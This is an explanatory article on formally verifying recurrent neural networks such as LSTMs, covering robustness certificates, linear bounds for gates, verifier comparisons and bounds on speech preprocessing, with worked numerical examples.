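# Verifying recurrent neural networks in speech, language and control

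## What does it mean to verify a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence, such as a sound recording, a sentence or a stream of sensor readings, one element at a time. After each element, it stores a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which it uses along with the next element in the next step's computation. A feedforward network, by contrast, computes each output from a single input, without using anything stored from earlier inputs. Verifying an RNN means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in some set. The set is usually infinite, so testing cannot cover every input.

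### The plain update and the LSTM

For the simplest kind, the Elman network, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a definition that comes down to two formulas:

hₜ = φ(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ + b)

yₜ = ψ(V·hₜ + d)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ the hidden state and yₜ the output. Training sets the weight matrices W, U and V and the offsets b and d. The functions φ and ψ are usually nonlinear. Common choices are ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged; tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1; and the sigmoid σ, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can process sequences of any length. A classifier uses only the output after the last element, which holds one score per label, and picks the label with the highest score.

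Plain networks of this kind are hard to train on long sequences, because the training signal fades on its way back through the steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second stored vector, the cell state cₜ, and controls it through gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, write one step as follows, where [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] is the old hidden state joined to the new input and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

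- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i)
- candidate: c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_c)
- cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o)
- hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

A forget-gate entry near 0 erases the matching entry of the cell state, and an entry near 1 keeps it. The input gate controls how much of the candidate enters the cell state, and the output gate controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler, with one fewer gate and no separate cell state.

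Most large speech and language models are now transformers, which relate all the elements of a sequence to one another instead of passing a state along. Recurrent networks are still used mainly where data arrive as a stream or memory is scarce. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes the RNN transducer as a dominant architecture for streaming speech recognition in production. Often only one component of such a system is recurrent. The recogniser in *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026), for example, processes the sound with a different kind of network and uses an LSTM only for the text it has produced so far. On small chips, a recurrent network may do all the modelling of time. *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* (2026) describes a GRU that spots keywords on a reconfigurable chip, and *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) describes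 a compact gated network that recognises human activities on a microcontroller with 16 kilobytes of program memory, where even a modest LSTM would need more than 50. *Beyond Model Size* (2026) instead replaces the GRU layers in a speech enhancer with convolutions, partly because recurrent state can drift over long recordings and accumulate rounding errors.

### What the proof has to cover

Much of the work on RNN verification comes out of security, which here means resistance to deliberate manipulation. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a voice command in traffic control, where someone adds faint noise to the word "stop" and the classifier outputs "go". They cite attacks that had already succeeded every time against DeepSpeech, a leading speech-to-text system of its day. In control, where the network steers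 a machine, researchers are also concerned with safety, meaning that the machine never reaches a bad state, whether or not anyone is trying to cause one.

What may vary and what must hold depend on the application.

| Application | What may vary | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | Every sample of the sound wave, by a small amount | The classifier outputs the same word |
| Speaker recognition | The features computed from the voice, within a narrow interval at every step | The same speaker keeps the highest score, up to a set number of steps |
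| Text | The choice of words, for instance among near-synonyms; in some work also their number | The text keeps its label |
| Sequence rules | The whole sequence, within a set of permitted ones | The network's verdicts agree with the rule |
| Control | The starting state of the machine, and sometimes disturbances on the way | The machine never enters a bad state |

The middle column describes the perturbation set, which is all the altered inputs that the proof must cover. For the first three rows, the usual requirement is local robustness. For a sequence x₁, …, xₘ that the network labels correctly, this means that the network gives the same label to every sequence whose k-th element lies within a distance ε of xₖ, for all k. A certificate is a proof that the right label scores higher than every other label throughout the perturbation set.

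A local certificate covers only one input and a specified set of perturbations to it. A certificate for one recording of "stop" does not carry over to another recording, even by the same speaker. A proof about faint noise on every sample does not cover a cough or a different accent. People choose the perturbation set, and the proof does not guarantee that it includes the changes an attacker or street noise would make.

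### Why a failed attack is no proof

An attack program can test robustness with relatively little computation. It starts from a correctly classified input and changes it repeatedly, within the permitted distance, in whatever direction most reduces the correct label's lead over the others. If it finds an input that the network mislabels, that counterexample disproves robustness. If it finds none, either no counterexample exists or the search missed it.

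*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Some of its properties are deliberately false, but the planted counterexamples are hard for standard attacks to find. A tool that treats a failed attack as a proof would therefore certify a false property. Correctly judging a property true or false earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

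A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Exact methods aim to be both, but this takes more computing time. Approximate methods give up completeness. They enclose the possible outputs in a larger region that is easier to compute, and certify the input if that region contains only correct answers. Otherwise they return "unknown", though the input may still be robust.

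Lin and Hong (2026) illustrate this with invented numbers in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. Suppose the right label's score is provably at least 0.18 and its strongest rival's is provably at most 0.21. These ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot certify the input. It then splits the range of one internal value at zero and bounds the scores separately for each half. The right label's lower bound now exceeds the rival's upper bound in both halves (0.23 against 0.19 in one, 0.27 against 0.17 in the other), which proves that the input is robust. The first attempt failed only because its bounds were too loose.

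Even a sound method may prove a property of a slightly different network from the one that runs, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while computers round. Ladner and colleagues point out that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary can appear or vanish depending on how the network is executed, and the competition could make such cases reproducible only by fixing one software environment. For most inputs, the margin is presumably far wider than the rounding error.

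Researchers report success using two measures that are easily confused. The certified share is the fraction of correctly classified test inputs for which the proof succeeds. Certified accuracy is the fraction of all test inputs that are classified correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Ryou and colleagues count only correctly classified inputs, so their figures are certified shares. One of their networks labels 83.6% of spoken digits correctly. If the proof succeeded for half of those, the certified share would be 50% and the certified accuracy about 42%. Neither measures how many inputs are robust, since an incomplete verifier fails to prove robustness for some inputs that are.

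### What recurrence adds to the difficulty

Most tools in this field were first developed for feedforward networks, many of them image classifiers, and recurrent networks still receive less attention. The benchmark overview for the 2026 competition lists network types for 25 benchmarks, and none is recurrent, although the software library behind the winning tool supports recurrent networks.

LSTMs are hard to verify partly because their gates multiply two uncertain quantities. Suppose input noise leaves a forget-gate entry between 0.4 and 0.6, and the stored number it multiplies between 1.9 and 2.1. The product can then lie anywhere from 0.76 to 1.26, a range of width 0.5 from two ranges of width 0.2. The true range may be narrower, because both factors depend on the same earlier inputs and need not reach their extremes together. The better verifiers track this dependence with linear bounds,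 which are flat surfaces above and below the function's curved one. Ryou and colleagues note that no simple formula gives the best such surfaces for products such as σ(x)·tanh(y), although one exists for ReLU, sigmoid or tanh alone.

The other part is that uncertainty passes from step to step. A network with a single hidden number is enough to show it:

hₜ = ReLU(w·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with h₀ = 0

Suppose every input lies between 0.9 and 1.1. After one step, h lies in the same range, which has width 0.2. Each later step multiplies the width by w, and the new input adds another 0.2. With w = 1.5, the widths are 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and 1.625, and they keep growing. With w = 0.5, they are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and they never reach 0.4.

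Every value in this example stays positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the ranges are exact. The spread comes from the network itself, and a better verifier could not remove it. Whether the spread is a problem depends on the requirement. Suppose h₄ must stay below 8.5. With w = 1.5 and inputs of exactly 1, h₄ is 8.125, which meets the requirement, but other permitted inputs can push it as high as 8.94, which does not.

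An approximate verifier adds error of its own. For example, if the input to a ReLU can lie anywhere between −0.04 and 0.09, the tightest straight line above the ReLU on that range has a value of 0.028 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. This excess is small, but in a recurrent network the verifier carries it into the next step and adds more there. Lin and Hong say this accumulation is why scalable methods so often fail to verify inputs that are in fact robust.

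Lin and colleagues saw this effect in LSTMs that classify images of handwritten digits, reading each image as a sequence of frames. With the noise level, the number of layers and the number of hidden units fixed, the share of inputs that their method could verify fell from 83% with four frames to 53% with seven. With the older method of Ryou and colleagues, it fell from 45% to 14%. Each sequence length used a different trained network, so length may not explain the whole drop.

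### Unrolling, and its price

An RNN that runs for a fixed number of steps is a feedforward network in disguise. For three steps of the example above,

h₃ = ReLU(w·ReLU(w·ReLU(x₁) + x₂) + x₃)

and the loop has gone. Unrolling does this for any RNN: it makes one copy of the network per time step and connects the hidden state of each copy to the next. The result computes exactly the same function, and any verifier for feedforward networks that can handle its operations applies. For a controller the copies must also alternate with a model of the machine it steers.

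Unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes, according to Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. With 100 units and 200 steps, that is 19,900 extra nodes. In the worst case, the effort of exact verification grows exponentially with the size of the network. Real applications can run for hundreds of steps, so Jacoby and colleagues considered unrolling practical only for small networks and short sequences.

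Some proofs don't need a copy of the network for each step. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether h in the example can reach 16 within five steps when w = 1 and the inputs range from −3 to 3. It cannot, because each step adds at most 3, so h is at most 3t after t steps, which is 15 after five. The statement "h is at most 3t" is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every step preserves it. Checking it takes one copy of the network, however many steps there are. The hard part is finding an invariant strong enough to rule out the bad outcome.

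Without a limit on the number of steps, some questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. Bollig proves this for networks that process symbols from a finite alphabet, with ReLU in the loop and a sigmoid at the output. The undecidable question is whether any sequence gets a score of at least one half. Such networks can simulate probabilistic automata, which move between states at random as they process symbols, and the same question is undecidable for those automata. A sound verifier for sequences of unlimited length must therefore leave some queries unanswered or accept only a restricted class of networks. The example with w = 0.5 suggests what a useful restriction might look like, because each step in it halves the uncertainty carried over from earlier steps.

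## How are the gates of an LSTM bounded?

Verifiers for feedforward networks can handle most of the operations in an unrolled LSTM, but not the three products that each memory unit computes at every step. In terms of the gates' inputs, the forget gate's product has the form σ(x)·y, and those of the input and output gates have the form σ(x)·tanh(y). A layer of 32 units that reads seven elements contains up to 3 × 32 × 7 = 672 such products. A verifier that uses linear bounds needs one plane below and one plane above each product, and much of the research since 2019 has been about choosing those planes.

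### Why there is no formula for the best plane

For a function of one variable, simple geometry gives the best line. Over a range of positive inputs, for example, the graph of tanh bends downwards, so the line joining its end points lies below the graph and any tangent lies above it. Over negative inputs, these positions are reversed.

This approach fails for a product of two variables, which forms a surface over a rectangle. The surface σ(x)·y is saddle-shaped at every point, meaning that it bends upwards in one direction and downwards in another. This is because the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives, −(σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)))², is always negative. Every tangent plane therefore cuts through the surface, and none can serve as a bound. The surface σ(x)·tanh(y) is saddle-shaped wherever x is zero or negative, but for positive x it can also form a dome (where y is positive) or a bowl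 (where y is negative), so one rectangle can contain all three shapes. Ryou and colleagues describe the search for the best lower plane as an optimisation problem with six unknowns: the plane's three coefficients, two coordinates confined to the rectangle, and a multiplier for the condition that the plane stays below the surface.

The crudest solution is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes only a lower and an upper bound for each product. It is fast and always sound, but it does not track how the product depends on its two factors.

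### One gate worked by hand

A toy cell from the same paper shows what this information is worth. The cell has no memory and reads a single number x between −1.2 and 1.2. One of its two units feeds 0.5x + 1 into all of its gates, so the number o that enters the output gate lies between 0.4 and 1.6. The cell value is c = σ(0.5x + 1)·tanh(0.5x + 1), which ranges from 0.23 to 0.77. (The paper prints a wider range for c that extends below zero, where the plane below would not be a valid bound.) The unit outputs h = σ(o)·tanh(c), and one lower plane for it is

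h ≥ 0.04·o + 0.46·c + 0.01

At the corners of the rectangle, the values are as follows.

| o | c | σ(o)·tanh(c) | Plane | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.135 |
| 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.135 |
| 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.538 | 0.428 | 0.135 |

The plane lies below the surface at all four corners. For this rectangle, that proves the plane lies below the surface everywhere, because the surface bends downwards along each axis when o and c are both positive, so the gap between surface and plane is smallest at a corner.

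The interval bound is the smallest possible gate value times the smallest possible tanh, σ(0.4)·tanh(0.23), or about 0.135. It is slightly tighter than the plane at the lowest corner, but it stays at 0.135 across the whole rectangle, while the plane rises with the surface. Suppose a later layer computes h − 0.4·c, and the verifier has to show that the result is positive. With the interval bound, the verifier can only guarantee a result of at least 0.135 − 0.4 × 0.77, or about −0.17, so it cannot prove the property. With the plane, it can prove the property, because the result is at least 0.04·o + 0.06·c + 0.01, which is never less than 0.04. This is close to the true minimum of 0.043.

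### Choosing the plane

POPQORN (Ko and colleagues, 2019) was the first method to carry linear bounds of this kind through recurrent networks. It searches for each plane by gradient-based optimisation, adjusting the coefficients in small steps to improve the bound. According to Ryou and colleagues, it runs this search twice for every neuron in the LSTM and is not guaranteed to find the best plane.

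Cert-RNN, by Du and colleagues (2021), uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope describes each uncertain quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which lies between −1 and 1. If a and b are both 1 + 0.2·e, with the same noise term e, then a − b is exactly zero. Intervals would lose this connection, placing a and b each between 0.8 and 1.2 and their difference between −0.4 and 0.4. Zonotopes represent sums exactly but not products, which Cert-RNN bounds by working through separate cases. Lin and colleagues report that Cert-RNN did better than POPQORN in experiments. They also describe RNN-Guard, by Zhang and colleagues (2023), which addresses attacks that alter several frames of a sequence at once. Its modified zonotope, InterZono, is reportedly twice as precise as the ordinary kind.

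PROVER, the verifier of Ryou and colleagues, replaces POPQORN's search with a small linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. For a lower plane A·x + B·y + C, it first picks points (xᵢ, yᵢ) at random in the rectangle, 100 of them in the experiments. It then chooses A, B and C to

minimise the sum of σ(xᵢ)·tanh(yᵢ) − (A·xᵢ + B·yᵢ + C) over all sampled points,

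subject to A·xᵢ + B·yᵢ + C ≤ σ(xᵢ)·tanh(yᵢ) at each of them.

The surface is curved, but its heights at the sampled points are fixed numbers, so the problem is linear in its three unknowns. As the number of points grows, the solution approaches the plane with the least volume between it and the surface.

With a finite sample, however, the plane may cut through the surface between the points. Suppose the sample for the toy gate had missed the lowest corner, and the program had returned 0.04·o + 0.46·c + 0.02. At that corner the plane's height would be 0.142, which is 0.0065 above the surface. PROVER corrects this by finding the most that the plane rises above the surface anywhere in the rectangle and lowering the whole plane by that amount. Here, that would reduce the constant from 0.02 to 0.0135.

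The repair makes the bound sound only if the worst violation is exact. Let F be the height of the surface minus that of the plane. Its minimum must lie at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along that edge is zero, or at an interior point where the slopes in both directions are zero. Writing s for σ(x) and t for tanh(y), the conditions are:

- on an edge where x is fixed: 1 − t² = B/s
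- on an edge where y is fixed: s·(1 − s) = A/t
- in the interior: s⁴ − (2 + B)·s³ + (1 + 2B)·s² − B·s − A² = 0

Eliminating t from the two slope equations gives the last condition, which has at most four solutions. PROVER can then find the true minimum of F by evaluating it at a few points and taking the smallest value. For the other product, σ(x)·y, it only needs to check the corners and the edges with y fixed, because the surface is a saddle and has no minimum in its interior. Earlier work on images combined sampling and linear programming in the same way, but needed a computationally intensive search to find the shift.

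DeepPrism, which Lin and colleagues presented in November 2025, also solves a linear program over sampled points and shifts the result, but it uses a different measure of what makes a plane good. The upper and lower planes, together with four vertical walls on the edges of the rectangle, enclose a block with slanted ends that contains the whole surface. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the two planes at the centre. Its surface area is harder to express linearly, so DeepPrism uses a stand-in, the spread, which is the sum of the differences in height between each plane's corners and its centre. The program then minimises

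0.674 × (distance between the planes at the centre) + 0.326 × (spread)

over all six coefficients at once. The weight 0.674 came from trying every value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one that gave the best average margin.

The formula doesn't support the paper's explanation that the improvement comes from treating the two planes as a pair, whereas PROVER computes them separately. Every term and constraint in the program involves only one plane, so two separate programs would find the same pair. The volume term isn't really new either, because PROVER's average gap approaches the height at the centre, plus a constant, as the sample grows. DeepPrism does depend less on which points it samples, but the only other new element is the penalty on tilt.

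That penalty is strong. For a lower plane, DeepPrism's score is −0.674 times the height at the centre plus 0.326 times the spread, and lower is better. On the toy gate, PROVER's plane scores about −0.03 and the flat interval bound about −0.09, so the flat bound scores better. This seems at odds with the h − 0.4·c example, where the proof succeeded because of the tilt. It may be because slopes multiply as the verifier works back through the steps, so a flatter plane passes on less of the error from earlier steps, although it also keeps less of the useful dependence.

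### From planes to a certificate

Certifying an input requires a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each rival. PROVER computes this bound by back-substitution, a procedure from DeepPoly, a 2019 verifier for feedforward networks. Back-substitution starts at the last layer, where the lead is a weighted sum of the final hidden values. PROVER replaces each hidden value with its lower plane if its weight is positive and its upper plane if its weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the numbers that enter the gates and the cell values, which PROVER replaces in turn until only the original inputs remain.

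In the toy cell this takes two replacements. The paper's lower plane for the cell value is 0.07·i + 0.27·g + 0.09, where i enters the input gate and g the candidate. Putting this into the plane for h, and using the fact that o, i and g all equal 0.5x + 1, gives

h ≥ 0.04·(0.5x + 1) + 0.46·(0.34·(0.5x + 1) + 0.09) + 0.01 ≈ 0.098·x + 0.248

The minimum of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Here the centre is 0 and ε is 1.2, so h is at least 0.248 − 1.2 × 0.098, or 0.13. The true minimum is 0.134.

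The verifier also uses back-substitution to compute the rectangles. Before it can fit planes to a gate at step 5, it must find the range of the numbers that enter that gate by substituting back through steps 4, 3, 2 and 1. A loose plane at step 1 therefore loosens the final bound both directly and by enlarging the rectangles of all later gates, whose planes then fit less tightly.

The tightest plane for each gate does not always give the tightest bound on the lead, because a plane may be loose where the final comparison is close. PROVER therefore computes five candidate planes for each bound. It gets one by sampling from the whole rectangle and the other four by sampling from triangles, two from cutting the rectangle along each diagonal. It then shifts all five until they are valid on the whole rectangle. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so PROVER adjusts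 the weights by gradient descent to raise the guaranteed lead, for up to 100 rounds per rival label.

For the toy gate, only two of the five planes are distinct. The first is the plane in the table above. The second, 0.13·o + 0.63·c − 0.17, is much closer to the surface than the first at the highest corner (0.523, against 0.538 for the surface) and much further from it at the lowest (0.027, against 0.135). Gradient descent gives the first a total weight of 0.31 and the second 0.69, so the combined plane is roughly 0.10·o + 0.58·c − 0.11. Ryou and colleagues report that treating every gate this way raises this unit's guaranteed lead over the other from −0.11 to 0.01, and the proof succeeds. The real lead never drops below about 0.10, so even the improved bound understates the smallest lead by about 0.09.

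Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, but the method remains sound because every setting of the weights gives a valid bound. At worst, a poor search leads to "unknown". PROVER's use of gradient descent also takes less computation than POPQORN's, because PROVER applies it once to the whole network for each rival label, while POPQORN applies it to every neuron separately.

Splitting ranges, as in the earlier example from Lin and Hong (June 2026), can also tighten a bound. They apply it to POPQORN's bounds. Choosing which values to split is difficult because each one doubles the number of cases. Their method considers only hidden values whose range crosses zero, ranks them by SHAP score (an estimate of how much each value contributes to the right label's score), and keeps the top five. It splits the earliest of these first, since a tighter bound at an early step also tightens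 the bounds at all later steps. The experiments allowed at most 31 splits, enough to split five values in every branch (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16).

The natural place to split ReLU is zero, because the function is a straight line on either side. Sigmoid and tanh have no such point, so the method splits them where the total area between the upper and lower lines is smallest. Splitting at an end of the range is the same as not splitting, so the best split is never worse than the original bound.

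### Results on images and motion data

Most comparisons between these methods use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with each image cut into a sequence of frames. To compare PROVER with POPQORN, Ryou and colleagues trained an LSTM with one layer of 32 units on images cut into seven frames. They compared the methods on only ten images because POPQORN was so slow. They perturbed one frame at a time and looked for the largest perturbation each method could certify. PROVER certified larger perturbations than POPQORN at every frame, both with single planes and with mixtures.

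The first frame is the hardest case because its uncertainty passes through all seven steps. On this frame, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with mixtures, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds. At that rate, POPQORN would take two and a half days to certify a hundred images. Ten images are too few to estimate the difference in accuracy precisely, but the difference in speed is large.

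In a second experiment, they perturbed all frames at once by up to 0.01. The certified shares below are out of the first 100 correctly classified images.

| Frames | Layers | Units per layer | Single planes | Mixtures | Seconds per image (mixtures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
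| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Lengthening the sequence from four frames to seven lowered the certified share from 91% to 63% with mixtures, while widening the layers from 32 units to 128 did not lower it. Adding layers sharply reduced the share certified with single planes, but not with mixtures. The paper suggests that more layers give gradient descent more weights to adjust, and so more ways to find a proof. The advantage of mixtures also grew with the size of the perturbation. With two layers and a perturbation of 0.013, mixtures certified 89% of the images, compared with 39% for single planes.

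Lin and colleagues compared DeepPrism with PROVER and RNN-Guard on networks of the same sizes, with a slightly larger perturbation of 0.012. This is about 3 of the 255 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. With seven frames, DeepPrism certified 53%, PROVER 14% and RNN-Guard 7%. The first two figures are the ones mentioned earlier and refer to single planes. With four frames and three layers, DeepPrism certified 59%, PROVER 25% and RNN-Guard 20%. With seven frames, DeepPrism took 3.0 seconds per image, PROVER 2.7 and RNN-Guard 10.9.

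Lin and colleagues found that when the verifier mixes several planes, DeepPrism is only slightly better than PROVER and takes longer. They say its lead shrinks because gradient descent makes up for most of the difference between the starting planes. The large gaps in the single-plane comparison therefore matter mainly to someone who can't spare the extra minutes for mixtures.

The way the rectangle is divided can matter more than the objective. For a two-layer network with four frames and a perturbation of 0.014, DeepPrism certified 72% of the images with PROVER's four triangles, 93% with four smaller rectangles and 96% with sixteen. The average time rose from 17 seconds to 20 and then 39. For a one-layer network, the same changes made almost no difference (70%, 70% and 72%). With seven frames, the share rose from 20% to 27% and then 32%. The share for that network also depended heavily on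 the size of the perturbation, as DeepPrism certified 70% with four triangles when the perturbation was 0.011.

Lin and Hong tested splitting on networks of up to 128 units and 45 steps, but their LSTMs had at most 32 units and seven steps. They raised the perturbation in increments of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could make the proof succeed at that perturbation. It did so for 38 of the 49 images on which the plain bounds had failed in LSTMs with eight units and two steps, and for 8 of 50 in LSTMs with 32 units and seven steps. Splitting also succeeded less often with more steps in plain tanh networks with 16 units that classified small colour photographs, where the number fell from 35 of 50 with eight steps to 16 with 32 steps. Each added step brings more approximation error, so a fixed number of splits removes a smaller fraction of the total.

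These figures are not comparable with the certified shares above, because a rescued image may have gained as little as 0.001 in certified perturbation and the experiments did not exclude images that the network had misclassified. The baseline was also POPQORN, the oldest of the methods. It is still unknown how much splitting would add to PROVER's mixtures or to DeepPrism.

The largest network in this group of studies classifies human activity from motion sensors. Ryou and colleagues trained an LSTM with four layers of 256 units on recordings of acceleration and rotation, taken 50 times a second and cut into half-second windows. It distinguishes six activities with 88% accuracy. PROVER certified more inputs with mixtures than with single planes at every noise level. It ran faster on this network than on their much smaller spoken-word networks, because with six labels it only has to compare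 the correct one with five others. In this approach, the number of labels and the number of steps can affect running time more than the number of units does.

### Independent comparison and rounding errors

In all of these comparisons, the developers of one of the competing tools chose the networks and ran the rival programs. The annual competition provides little independent evidence, because its 2026 overview, by Ladner and colleagues, identifies no benchmark as recurrent. The overview gives no network type for five benchmarks, one of which, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, consists of a single network and 50 properties. Even the benchmark on sensor readings over time uses convolutional networks, which predict the remaining life of aircraft parts.

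The lack of recurrent benchmarks isn't due to a lack of tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, supports recurrent networks, and so do PyRAT (third place) and NNV (fifth), according to their descriptions. But without a shared benchmark, nobody has tested these tools against PROVER or DeepPrism under the competition's rules, which heavily penalize certifying a false property.

A more basic concern is rounding, which affects the verifier's arithmetic as well as the network's. The formula for PROVER's shift is exact for real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1, so (1 + 10⁻⁸) − 1 gives 0, while (1 − 1) + 10⁻⁸ gives 10⁻⁸. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms. A verifier adds thousands of terms as it works back through an LSTM, so if the guaranteed lead is tiny, rounding errors may make the computed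 bound positive when the true one is not.

A computer also solves the interior equation for the shift only approximately. This error is fairly harmless because the difference between surface and plane hardly changes near its minimum. A small error in the minimum's position therefore causes a much smaller error in its value. Rounding in the rest of the calculation is probably the larger problem. A cautious implementation could lower every lower plane and raise every upper one by a small extra margin. Ryou and colleagues take a similar precaution in their bounds for audio preprocessing, where a threshold of 10⁻⁵ keeps rounding errors from producing the logarithm of a negative number.

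The 2026 competition dealt with the same problem in its rules for counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed counterexamples to violate the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the question, because one tool could correctly prove a property while another "disproved" it with an input slightly outside the permitted set. Inputs must now meet the conditions exactly. If an output misses its condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a rival that reported a proof.

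These rules settle disputes between tools, but they don't make the proofs safe against rounding. Among the competition's entries, PyRAT is described as floating-point sound, meaning that its bounds allow for rounding errors, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor and not on a graphics card. For the LSTM verifiers, the simplest safeguard would be to publish the guaranteed lead with each certificate. A lead of 0.01, as in the toy example, is far larger than typical rounding errors in such a small calculation, but a lead of 10⁻⁸ is not. The results tables for PROVER and DeepPrism give only the share of certified inputs and the running time, so a reader can't tell how many certificates have leads that small.

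## Can a spoken-word classifier be proved robust to noise?

The input to a speech classifier's network is a few numbers per frame, which a fixed program computes from the samples of the sound wave. An attacker changes the samples, so a proof has to start with bounds on the waveform and carry them through that program before it reaches the LSTM. Ryou and colleagues built PROVER to do this, and they describe it as the first verifier able to certify realistic speech classifiers that use recurrent networks.

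The property to prove is local robustness, which requires the classifier to give the same word label to a recording with samples s₁, …, sₙ and to every waveform whose samples each lie within ε of the corresponding sᵢ. Because the samples can vary independently, these waveforms include the recording with added hiss, hum or any pattern an attacker might compute, as long as no sample changes by more than ε.

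The same ε matters more in a quiet recording than in a loud one, so PROVER's noise model expresses it in decibels relative to the recording's peak:

noise level = 20·log₁₀(ε / largest |sⱼ|)

Each drop of 20 decibels divides ε by ten, so ε is one ten-thousandth of the peak at −80 dB and one hundred-thousandth at −100 dB.

### From the sound wave to the network's input

The program starts with pre-emphasis, which subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample. This strengthens the high frequencies, which are weak in speech, but it can also magnify noise. If two neighbouring samples are 1,000 and 1,010, the result is 1,010 − 970 = 40. Noise of up to 3 on each sample is about 0.3% of either sample, but it can change the result by 3 + 0.97 × 3 = 5.91, or about 15%.

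Next, the program cuts the signal into frames and multiplies each one by a Hamming window, a bell-shaped curve that fades out the frame's edges. A Fourier transform then turns the frame into one complex number per frequency. Pre-emphasis, windowing and the Fourier transform only multiply samples by constants and add the results, so PROVER combines them into a single matrix, M₁, which produces the real and imaginary parts separately. The whole pipeline is:

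- Y = S·M₁ (pre-emphasis, windowing and Fourier transform)
- θ = Y ⊙ Y (squaring every entry)
- X̃ = θ·M₂ (adding up the squares and applying the Mel filters)
- X = log X̃ (logarithm of every entry)

The second matrix, M₂, adds the squared real and imaginary parts to get the power at each frequency, then applies the Mel filters. Each filter takes a weighted sum of the power around one frequency, using triangular weights, and the spacing of the filters imitates human hearing. PROVER's speech classifiers use ten filters, so each frame reaches the network as ten numbers.

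Linear bounds pass through both matrices exactly. The verifier loses precision only at the square and the logarithm.

### Bounding the square and the logarithm

These functions have only one variable, so the best lines have simple formulas, unlike the planes for the gates. The graph of the square bends upwards. For an input x between l and u, PROVER normally uses the line joining the end points as the upper bound and the tangent at the midpoint as the lower bound:

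upper line: (l + u)·x − l·u

lower line: (l + u)·x − ((l + u)/2)²

If x lies between 2 and 3, for example, its square lies between 5x − 6.25 and 5x − 6. The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so the two kinds of line swap places:

lower line: log l + (x − l)/(u − l)·log(u/l)

upper line: 2x/(l + u) − 1 + log((l + u)/2)

Ryou and colleagues describe this upper line as parallel to the lower one, but their formula gives the tangent at the midpoint, which is less steep. The formula is the sound choice because a parallel line through the same point would dip below the curve.

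The square needs one more adjustment because its result is passed to the logarithm, which is undefined for negative numbers and falls without limit as its input approaches zero. The square's lower line can be negative even though a square cannot. For x between 1 and 5, for example, the tangent at the midpoint is 6x − 9, which is −3 at x = 1. For positive ranges, the line can drop below zero only when u is more than three times l, that is, when noise can change a Fourier value by more than half.

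In that case, PROVER uses a different tangent, one that equals the small positive threshold δ = 10⁻⁵ at the low end of the range. For x between 1 and 5, this tangent is almost exactly the line 4x − 4. It stays positive, but at x = 5 it reaches only 16, compared with 21 for the midpoint tangent and 25 for the true square.

If the range of x includes zero, the lower line is zero. The same Mel band must then contain at least one other frequency whose value the noise cannot bring to zero, or the band's logarithm has no finite lower bound. Quiet stretches of a recording are therefore the hardest to bound, because ε is the same throughout. Suppose a feature depends on a single Fourier value. If that value is 1 and noise can change it by up to 0.0001 in either direction, the logarithm of its square varies over a range of about 0.0004. In a stretch where the value is only 0.001, the same noise gives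 a range of about 0.4, a thousand times as wide.

The sloping lines, like the planes for the gates, preserve the relationship between quantities that share the same noise, which plain intervals lose. This relationship matters here because neighbouring Mel filters overlap, so one Fourier value can affect two features.

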